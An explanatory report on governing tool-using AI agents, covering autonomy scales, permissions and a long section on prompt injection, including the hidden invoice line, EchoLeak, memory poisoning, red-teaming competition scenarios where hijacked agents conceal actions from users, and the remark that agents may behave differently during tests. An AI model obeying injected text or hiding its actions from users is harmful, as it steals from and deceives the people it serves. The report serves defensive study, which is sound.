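# Governing AI agents: the risks of autonomous tool-using systems and the threat models proposed for them

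## What an AI agent is and what it changes for governance

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools, without a person directing each step. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Agents write and repair software, research questions on the web, shop online and operate computers through the same screens people use. Early commercial examples include OpenAI's Operator, Cognition's Devin and Google's Deep Research. An agentic AI system consists of one or more agents together with their tools, memory, data sources and permissions. Governing such systems involves laws and many ordinary decisions about which accounts an agent may open, who tests and monitors it, and who pays for any damage it does.

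People in the field disagree about what counts as an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic reserves the word for systems where language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A fixed script that books the same meeting room every Monday could count as an agent under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's, because no model chooses the steps. The model's choice of steps is also the main reason agents are hard to govern.

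### The working cycle

Suppose a company sets up an agent to pay its suppliers, and an employee asks it to pay every invoice that fell due this week.

The request goes first to the harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its input, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. The harness assembles all the text the model receives, called the context, from the company's standing instructions, the employee's request, a description of each available tool, and perhaps notes from earlier sessions. The model processes this text and outputs a tool call, which is short structured text that names a tool and the inputs for it. The call might search the accounts inbox for invoices. The model cannot open the inbox itself. The harness checks the call against its rules, runs it, and adds the result to the context. With the invoices now in its context, the model proposes another call, perhaps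 to look up the matching purchase order, and later one to make a payment. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a closing message instead of a tool call, or the harness reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of steps.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop of planning, action and tool calling, with two kinds of memory. Short-term memory keeps track of the current task. Long-term memory is stored separately and outlasts the session, so a note about a supplier's new bank account can affect a payment months later. Tools are the functions the agent can call to read or change something outside the model. Permissions limit what the agent can do with those tools, such as which inbox or bank account it can use and how much money it can move.

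The division of labour matters for control because the model only produces text, while the harness and the tools carry out every action. A payment limit that the harness enforces therefore holds whatever the model produces. If the limit is only written into the standing instructions, it is just more text in the context, and the model may not follow it.

A chatbot goes through one turn of this, responding to text with text, and a person decides what to do with the result. Asked about the invoices, it could draft a list of payments for a clerk to check and enter at the bank. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a joint guide of May 2026 by cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), makes the same distinction between generative AI, which makes content for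 people to use, and agentic AI, which connects to other software and acts.

### Agency as a matter of degree

According to the Five Eyes agencies, agentic systems differ from earlier products built on language models in that they accomplish underspecified objectives, act autonomously, pursue goals and make long-term plans.

The list closely resembles one from three years earlier. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to define agency as something a system either has or lacks, and gave four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

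- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it had a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

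Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the review. A more agentic system is given only the topic and does all of this itself, so the person no longer chooses which papers count as relevant.

The lists differ in one item, and the older version is better. The Five Eyes agencies list autonomous action, while Chan and colleagues list directness of impact, which they deliberately distinguish from autonomy. They point out that many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect nothing beyond the product on the line. An agent that works all night on a test copy of a database is likewise autonomous and nearly harmless.

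Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, make room for both. They use four dimensions and grade each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. Efficacy is the power to affect an environment, weighted by how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim to goals that the agent must break into many competing subgoals, and generality runs from one task to the whole range of human cognitive work. They then score four systems, two of them well outside the family of language-model agents:

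| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These scores are the two researchers' judgements, and both language models are now several generations old. The table still shows that systems can match on one dimension and differ widely on another. For example, AlphaGo matches Claude on autonomy but can only play Go.

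The efficacy scale, though, has no clear place for the invoice agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel sort environments into simulated ones, mediated ones (where the system affects the world only through human intermediaries) and physical ones (where it handles tangible objects). A bank transfer that an agent makes through a payment interface fits none of these, because it has real, possibly irreversible effects but involves no human intermediary and no tangible object. They place Claude with tools "primarily" in the mediated column while noting that it can act more directly through such interfaces. They also say that the matrix needs refinement, which is central to assessing software agents.

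### Levels of autonomy

Graded scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment through the car industry's levels of driving automation. For agents, it adopts the five-level scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. Each level is named for what is left for the user to do. To show the differences, the paper runs one request through all five levels with the same model, tools and computer, a request to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

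| Level | User's role | What happens to the research request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on demand and completes lines of code |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it; they divide the work, and the user can take over any part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking for the user's preferences along the way; the user can pause it and request changes |
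| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it cannot go on alone, for instance at a login screen, or to get approval for a consequential step |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch |

The scale rests on the argument that autonomy is a design decision. A very capable agent can operate at level 2 if its builder makes it consult the user, and a weak one can operate at level 5 on a simple task. If that is right, a model's capability alone can't determine how much freedom an agent should have. Other scales don't separate autonomy from capability. The one that Lazer and colleagues use runs from fixed responses at level 0 to continuous planning and learning at level 4, so a system moves up by becoming more capable.

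Feng and colleagues do not quite separate design from capability themselves. To find an agent's level, they propose running it on a set of tasks without help, then adding user involvement round by round until it passes some threshold of success. An agent that passes alone counts as level 5. But an agent can fail alone because it was designed to stop and ask or because it was not capable enough, and the procedure adds help in both cases. They offer the procedure as a sketch, without results. A single level per agent is also coarse, since the invoice agent might search the inbox unsupervised but still need a signature for any payment above a set sum.

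There is little dispute about full autonomy, the top of the scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard it as undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its behaviour is robustly aligned with what people want and its capabilities are significantly limited. Feng and colleagues, who call it level 5, accept that its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They think the case for it is strongest in closed environments or in work too complex for a person to improve.

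### What changes for governance

The person who reads a chatbot's answer is a safeguard, though an unreliable one. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed agents, notes that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they read, as when someone runs malicious code that a model wrote, whereas an agent can break into a website directly. Rules about content do not cover such actions. A filter that checks an agent's text for offensive or false sentences will not stop a payment to the wrong account, because the payment contains neither.

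Agents also act on authority that someone has delegated to them. Chan and colleagues borrow from principal-agent theory, which economists use to study cases where one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) whose information and incentives differ from its own. The employee who typed one sentence about invoices delegated the search of an inbox, the reading of contracts and the movement of money, and probably pictured only the last of these. The Five Eyes agencies write that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among all AI security priorities. Some of its authors disclose that they work for firms that sell agent security or security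 testing.

A regulator that approves a model learns little about the agents that people will build on it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the profile of one underlying model may vary greatly with its environment and tools. Their table is not evidence for this, because its chat-only and tool-using systems run on different models, but the reasoning holds without it. A model that can call only a calculator can do very little harm however badly it behaves, while the same model with a shell, a program that runs any command on a computer, can delete a company's files. For this reason, Feng and colleagues treat tools and autonomy as separate controls. Limiting an agent's tools restricts what it can do, and limiting its autonomy restricts how much it can do without being asked.

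Several parties share the decisions that produce any one action:

- The model developer trains the model and shapes which requests it refuses.
- The agent builder writes the harness, the standing instructions and the default limits.
- The tool provider runs the service behind a tool, such as a bank's payment interface, and usually writes the description from which the model selects it.
- The deployer puts the agent to work in an organisation, connects it to real accounts and decides when a person must approve.
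- The user gives it the task. In systems of several agents, the user can be another agent.

One firm often fills several of these roles. When different firms fill them and the invoice agent pays a forged bill, the deployer can blame the model, the model developer can blame the permissions, and the agent builder can say that the bank's tool should have flagged a new payee. Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system an agent does not shift moral responsibility to it, and they compare this to courts holding employers liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. Some person or organisation is therefore responsible, but the argument doesn't establish which one.

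Agents are also harder to test before release. A tester can put a large sample of questions to a chatbot and read the answers, but an agent that uses one of ten tools at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of tool calls, even without counting the different inputs to each call or the state of the inbox that day. Small faults also accumulate. If each step had an independent 99% chance of going right, a 100-step task would go right throughout only about 37% of the time. This figure is an illustration rather than an estimate, because real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. The Five Eyes agencies add that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated and may behave differently during tests. Even a sound test result may no longer apply once the agent's tools or environment change. Feng and colleagues propose certificates of an agent's maximum autonomy level,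 which a new tool or environment can invalidate.

### How long a task agents can complete

The best-known measure of how far agents can go alone comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the 50% time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run an AI agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

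p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The unit is human working time. A horizon of 12 hours does not mean that the agent runs for 12 hours.

By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) could complete tasks of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5 (August 2025) tasks of about 3 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reached 12 hours. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was measured at roughly 16 hours, though METR cautioned that measurements at that level are noisy (Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*).

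Time-horizon estimates are noisy. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66 because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could establish its upper limit. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

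METR's choice of tasks has also drawn criticism. The original set covered software and research work, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses limits that METR itself had listed: a program scores every task, none involves other agents, and few penalise mistakes. METR has tried to address these limits. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes longer and more open-ended tasks on which models did worse when the work needed judgement. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, arguing from data released by OpenAI and Google that agents inside those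 companies handle far shorter tasks than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. He had little or no comparable data from Anthropic.

For anyone deciding how closely to supervise an agent, the 50% success threshold matters more than the length of the tasks in hours. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that such a low bar does not address reliability at all, and the horizon at 80% success is much shorter. The horizon also counts all failures the same way, whether an agent gives up with an error message or deletes the wrong folder, though only the second failure calls for a governance regime.

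### Threat models and trust boundaries

A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, what could go wrong, how it could happen, and which safeguards address it. Its purpose is to distinguish dangerous failures from harmless ones. For the invoice agent, the things to protect include the company's money and its suppliers' bank details. One possible failure is a payment to a fraudster, which could result from a forged invoice, a stolen password or a false entry in long-term memory. The safeguards might be matching invoices against purchase orders and making a phone call before the first payment to any new account.

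Much of the work is finding trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. The invoice agent has one where a stranger's email enters the context, another where the model's proposed payment reaches the harness, and a third where notes from one session enter the next. Well-made conventional payment software guards the first boundary by treating an invoice purely as data, so nothing in the "amount" field can alter the program's instructions. In an agent, the company's instructions and the stranger's invoice arrive in the same context as text, and the model has no reliable way to separate instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't. An attacker can exploit this by writing instructions into the invoice, which is called prompt injection. This weakness is one reason security specialists have proposed threat-modelling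 methods specifically for agents.

A threat model for an agent also needs to treat the system itself as a possible attacker, which is rarely necessary for ordinary software. The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked threat modelling of AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure as the fifth most cost-effective security priority.

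## Hijacking an agent through what it reads

A fraudster may be able to steal money through the invoice agent without the company's passwords. He can send an invoice with an extra line, perhaps in white text on a white page, that tells any system reading it to use a different bank account. If the model follows that line, the agent sends the payment using the company's own bank access. Security engineers have long called an agent misused this way a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its authority for him.

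### Why models follow text they should only read

A model receives its context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes each new token from all the preceding ones. Markers show where the company's instructions end and where a tool result begins, and developers train models to give the company and the user priority over any outside text. This training makes a model less likely to obey instructions in a stranger's invoice, but it doesn't provide the firm barrier that conventional payment software has.

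Training a model to ignore every instruction in outside material would not work, because agents need some of those instructions. An agent paying an invoice may have to quote the reference number as instructed, and an agent installing software may have to follow the project's installation notes. The model has to judge which instructions belong to the user's task, and attackers write their text to mislead it.

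Indirect attacks, hidden in content that an agent processes, succeed more often than direct attacks typed into the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model that summer. About 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect attacks. The two sets of attacks differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

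### Where the text gets in

Web pages are the most open entry point because anybody can publish one. Anthropic notes in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model) that one malicious text on a public page can compromise every agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't need to choose victims. With email, the attacker chooses a target and sends the text to an inbox that the agent will eventually search.

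A trusted tool can return text written by strangers, such as product reviews from a shop's official interface or comments in a shared code repository. Vetting the tool does not cover that content. Tool descriptions are also a risk because they are all in the agent's context from the start, so a hostile one can influence the agent even if it never calls the tool. The provider can also rewrite a description after the deployer has approved it.

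An ordinary injection works only while the poisoned document is in the agent's context, and closing the session removes it. But if the injected text gets the agent to save a false note in long-term memory, the attack carries over into later sessions. By then the original document may be gone, someone else may be giving the task, and the note looks like something the agent recorded in the course of its work. The attacker no longer has to be present when, for example, a payment falls due. The damage is also harder to repair, because deleting the document leaves the note in place, and somebody has to find it among the genuine ones. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, demonstrated such an attack on ChatGPT in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory* (2024), using the memory to keep extracting data.

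Third-party plug-ins and software packages can contain malicious code as well as hostile text. Once a coding agent installs a malicious package, the package can run with whatever access the agent's computer gives it, regardless of how well the model resists hostile instructions. An update may also make a package malicious after the deployer has checked it.

### EchoLeak

In 2025 the firm Aim Security demonstrated a complete attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely sold assistant with access to an organisation's emails and files. The flaw, nicknamed EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

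The attack on Copilot began with an email from outside the organisation that contained instructions. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Copilot retrieved the email's text, followed the instructions, gathered internal data from beyond that email, and encoded the data in an outbound request that the attacker could observe. The victim did not have to click anything, and *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the case, describes it as the first real-world "zero-click" exploit of its kind. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw in the hosted service and reported no known exploitation against customers.

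*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier, similar flaw in Copilot, discovered in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user then had to click for the attack to work. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, but within a year or so EchoLeak could leak data without a click. Amazon dealt with a related leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. That kind of fix blocks one way of sending data out but leaves the model as easy to fool as before, so data can leak again if an attacker finds another way.

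Another case, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent sent the stolen data from the provider's servers, so monitoring on the user's computer or company network could miss it. The evidence is again a researcher's demonstration, and there are no known victims.

### The red-teaming competition

Demonstrations show that an attack is possible but give little evidence of how often it works. The largest public source of such evidence for indirect injection is a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several model developers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack 13 leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026)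 reports 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, with at least one against every model.

The organisers built 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer screen. In one, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing email and has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. To succeed, an attack usually had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply concealed that action from the user.

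Success rates per attempt differed widely between models:

| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

The other eight models fell between these extremes, with OpenAI's also among the more resistant. Attackers succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results (four others belonged to a pilot round) and against Opus in 13 of them. General capability explained little of the difference between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on a hard science test, yet Gemini was almost twice as easy to hijack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* therefore recommends that organisations compare models' resistance to hijacking when choosing one for an agent.

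Attacks also carried over between models, mostly in one direction. When the organisers replayed successful attacks, those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those found against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker can therefore reuse attacks developed against other models, which makes it hard to rely on an agent's obscurity for protection.

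The percentages don't measure how often deployed agents are hijacked. Attackers saw the whole conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger, which real attackers rarely do. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their filters, and most models ran without their extended reasoning mode. These conditions probably raise the rates, though the effect of reasoning is uncertain. Limiting each attack to a single turn lowers them, as does the concealment test, which excluded hijackings that the user could have noticed. Counting those, Gemini took the harmful action about 16% of the time, nearly double its rate in the table. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Anthropic, whose models came out best, had proposed the competition and advised on its design, though participants saw the models only under random names.

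### Results on the models of autumn 2026

Gray Swan has since repeated the event, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Developers now replay attacks from these rounds against their new models. Anthropic's system card uses 1,130 attacks from the first quarter, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses 1,810 from the first quarter and April. Both give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

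| Model | Anthropic's report | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

The columns are not comparable. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model in both, is seven points higher in OpenAI's report than in Anthropic's. The safeguards also differed. Anthropic tested its own models without added filters and competitors' models through their public services, which may include filters, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on.

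It is tempting to work out the risk over many attempts from the risk of one. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

Anthropic's figure for attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol is a 3.1% success rate for one attempt. The measured rate for fifteen attempts is 20%, well below the figure of about 38% expected if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. Weaknesses are evidently concentrated in certain scenarios that give way early, while others withstand repeated attacks. The average rate therefore matters less to a deployer than whether their own agent resembles one of the weak scenarios.

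Another weakness of replayed attacks as a test is that people found them against other, often older, models. OpenAI ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the original arena. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. A good score against attacks that people discovered may therefore reflect the limits of the human attackers more than the robustness of the model.

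Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in November 2026 in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They observe that fewer than 1% of the attacks from Gray Swan's arena succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To test whether the problem is solved, they set 16 cooperating AI agents to attack each model in 100 invented scenarios, with at most 320 tries per scenario. The agents failed against Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, in 66% of scenarios. They failed against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10%, and against each of three leading open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) in 1%.

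Argon's resistance depended heavily on the strength of the attacker. It withstood 150 tries by Gemini 3.8 Flash in all or nearly all scenarios, but the share fell to 87% when the attacker was another copy of Argon. If that pattern holds, an unchanged model will become less resistant after release as better attackers become available.

Two choices in the experiment make the risk look higher than it is in everyday use. Google turned off the defences it normally runs outside the model, and the attacker's goal was always a harmless but irrelevant action, such as recording a blood pressure reading during a request to book a tutor. A model that has learned to be wary of theft would have no reason to suspect such an action. Kurakin and colleagues argue that harmless steps can combine into a harmful sequence, and that an agent should not take orders from a tool result in any case. Their choice seems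 right for testing whether models separate instructions from data, but it makes the results weaker evidence about theft. The experiment also did not include Claude or GPT models.

### What trained resistance and filters can promise

Trained resistance comes with the model, so it costs a deployer almost nothing, and it has improved quickly. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red and reports that the share of indirect attacks withstood rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, about an 18-fold drop in failures. The test attacks come from the same automated programme used in training, so the results probably overstate the model's resistance somewhat, and the gain is smaller on Gray Swan's set. OpenAI says the training preserves the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks.

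Training lowers the rate of failure but doesn't guarantee that a model will resist the next attack, and such defences have a poor record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks that adapt to each one. Kurakin and colleagues report that attack success rates rose from nearly 0% to over 90%. Participants in the competition also broke Meta's SecAlign 70B, one of the 13 models included, even though it was trained specifically to withstand injection.

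Resistance also varies with what the attacker wants, so an agent that refuses to send files to a stranger may still copy a false figure into a report. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections against models that write compliance documents. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time on average against Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.7% against the weakest small open model. Against the older GPT-4o, attempts to override its instructions worked 30% of the time, but attempts to falsify the document's content worked every time.

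Filters are separate programs that inspect the text entering a model or the actions it tries to take. Anthropic's auto mode uses one component to flag tool results that look like injected instructions and another to block tool calls that look dangerous. In 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.70% of the time without these safeguards and never with them. For Claude Mythos 5 the rate fell from 29.7% to zero, which is stronger evidence for the safeguards because the unprotected model was much more vulnerable. In coding tests, where Anthropic used only the first component, attacks still succeeded against Opus 5 in 4 of 40 scenarios, down from 13.

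The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described the browser result as a possible turning point, but noted that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. The headline overstates what the test showed. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero failures would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. Anthropic designed and ran the test, and its comparison counts successful attacks but not false alarms. A filter that blocked one legitimate invoice in twenty would be a serious problem for an accounts department.

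### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Another approach assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled and limits the harm that can result. The best-known example is CaMeL, proposed by Debenedetti and colleagues in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL divides the work between two models, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and has no tools. A separate program, the interpreter, carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

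For the invoice agent, the privileged model would write a plan to find this week's invoices, have the quarantined model extract the supplier and amount from each, look up the supplier's account in the company's register, and pay. Suppose an invoice contains the fraudster's line about a new account, and the quarantined model follows it. The plan already exists, so the line cannot add a step to it. If the false account number gets into the data, its label shows that it came from an email, and a rule that account numbers must come from the register blocks the payment.

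The guarantee applies only to what the rules check. The plan takes the amount from the invoice, so an inflated amount would pass unless another rule compared it with the purchase order. Within those limits, the guarantee is stronger than anything training or filters provide, because it does not depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is.

On the evidence so far, CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of unprotected agents, which is only a rough indication of how much performance is lost. AgentDojo is also an easy test by now, as its fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by the autumn of 2025. CaMeL is more limiting on tasks outside the benchmark. An agent that must plan before it reads cannot easily handle a request such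 as "deal with whatever the suppliers are asking for", where the right next step depends on the emails. Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of the programming language Python, and that some features of this restricted form make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

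*CARI* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents, lists several related designs that place the barrier elsewhere. One of them, FIDES, labels data by how far it can be trusted and enforces rules on where it may go. Another, IsolateGPT, runs each untrusted plug-in in a separate context, which addresses the danger from plug-ins more directly than any training of the model could.

Deployers who can't rebuild an agent can apply a simpler rule, which is never to let one agent combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside. EchoLeak needed all three, so the attack would have failed without any one of them. The rule needs no special software and works however clever the injection is, but it only prevents leaks. An agent that reads strangers' text and can delete files is dangerous even without private data or an outside connection. The rule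 is also hardest to follow for the agents that companies most want. The invoice agent reads suppliers' emails, has access to their bank details and sends money out of the company, so following the rule would mean splitting it into separate agents or putting a person between the reading and the paying.

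## What an agent is allowed to do and in whose name

When the invoice agent requests a payment, the bank's software can check the credential attached to the request but not the reason for it. A forged invoice, a misread decimal point and a bad plan by the model can all produce the same valid request. Whatever the cause, the permissions behind the credential limit the damage. A program or person should therefore get only the access that the present task needs, a rule security engineers call least privilege.

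### How an agent gets its authority

An agent needs a credential to use most outside services. The simplest is an API key, a long secret string that a service accepts from anyone who presents it. An access token is similar, but an identity system issues it and can attach an expiry time and a list of permissions, known as scopes. When an app shows a screen asking to read someone's calendar, it is usually using OAuth 2.0, a standard for such tokens. Organisations also group permissions into roles, such as "accounts clerk", and can assign one to an agent as they would to a new employee. An agent may also run on an employee's computer under the employee's login, and it can then do almost anything the employee can.

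The quickest ways to give an agent access tend to grant the most access. In *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who work on digital identity at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe the usual shortcuts. People share their own passwords with agents or give them long-lived API keys, and often leave the keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

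### One task and three sets of permissions

Suppose the company set up the invoice agent with six permissions, enough for any job the finance department might have. A clerk now asks the agent to pay this week's invoices.

| Permission | Agent has it | Clerk has it | Task needs it | Allowed for this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read purchase orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
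| Pay registered suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read supplier contracts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes | No | No | No |
| Delete payment records | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read the clerk's payslip | No | Yes | No | No |

If A is the set of permissions the agent holds, U the set the user holds and T the set the task needs, the agent should be able to use only

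A ∩ U ∩ T

which here contains three permissions. If the company checks only A, anyone who can influence the agent can reach all six.

Checking U stops the agent from changing bank details for this clerk, even if a fraudster's invoice leads the model to try. If the finance director had given the task, her rights might have allowed the change, and then only checking T would have blocked it. The check has to run at every call because the sets can change while the agent works, for example when the clerk moves to another department or the agent starts its next task.

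As with CaMeL, an inflated invoice from a registered supplier still gets through unless a separate rule checks the amount. Somebody also has to define T, from the user's request or a fixed template, before the agent reads anything that could widen it. A vague request such as "sort out our supplier problems" makes T nearly as large as A.

### How permissions go wrong

Excess permissions often originate when an agent is being designed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners give the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs to see only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

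An agent's permissions also grow over time. An agent set up to read invoices might get payment rights to cover a busy week and access to contracts for an audit, then keep both because nobody removes them. Each addition had a good reason, so a reviewer who looks only at new requests would find nothing wrong. The Five Eyes agencies recommend revoking elevated rights as soon as a sub-task ends and auditing regularly for this kind of drift.

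Another fault is to check permission once and reuse the answer. In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, an organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to a customer-support agent without thoroughly reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over the component and, because the agent relies on stored approvals, can use account-management functions that should have required a new check each time. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

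In the confused deputy problem, a service checks the agent's rights but ignores the requester's. The agencies describe an update agent with write access across the file systems of company devices. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. Checking the insider's rights would have prevented the deletion, because the insider wasn't allowed to delete logs. The same check helps less against prompt injection, where the malicious instructions come from an outsider's document but the user is, for example, a clerk authorized to pay suppliers.

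The agencies' procurement scenario combines several of these faults. An organisation deploys an agent to approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and it reviews these permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's excessive privileges. The attacker uses carefully written requests to modify contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do, without triggering alerts. Detection is delayed because the activity appears in the audit logs as the work of a trusted agent.

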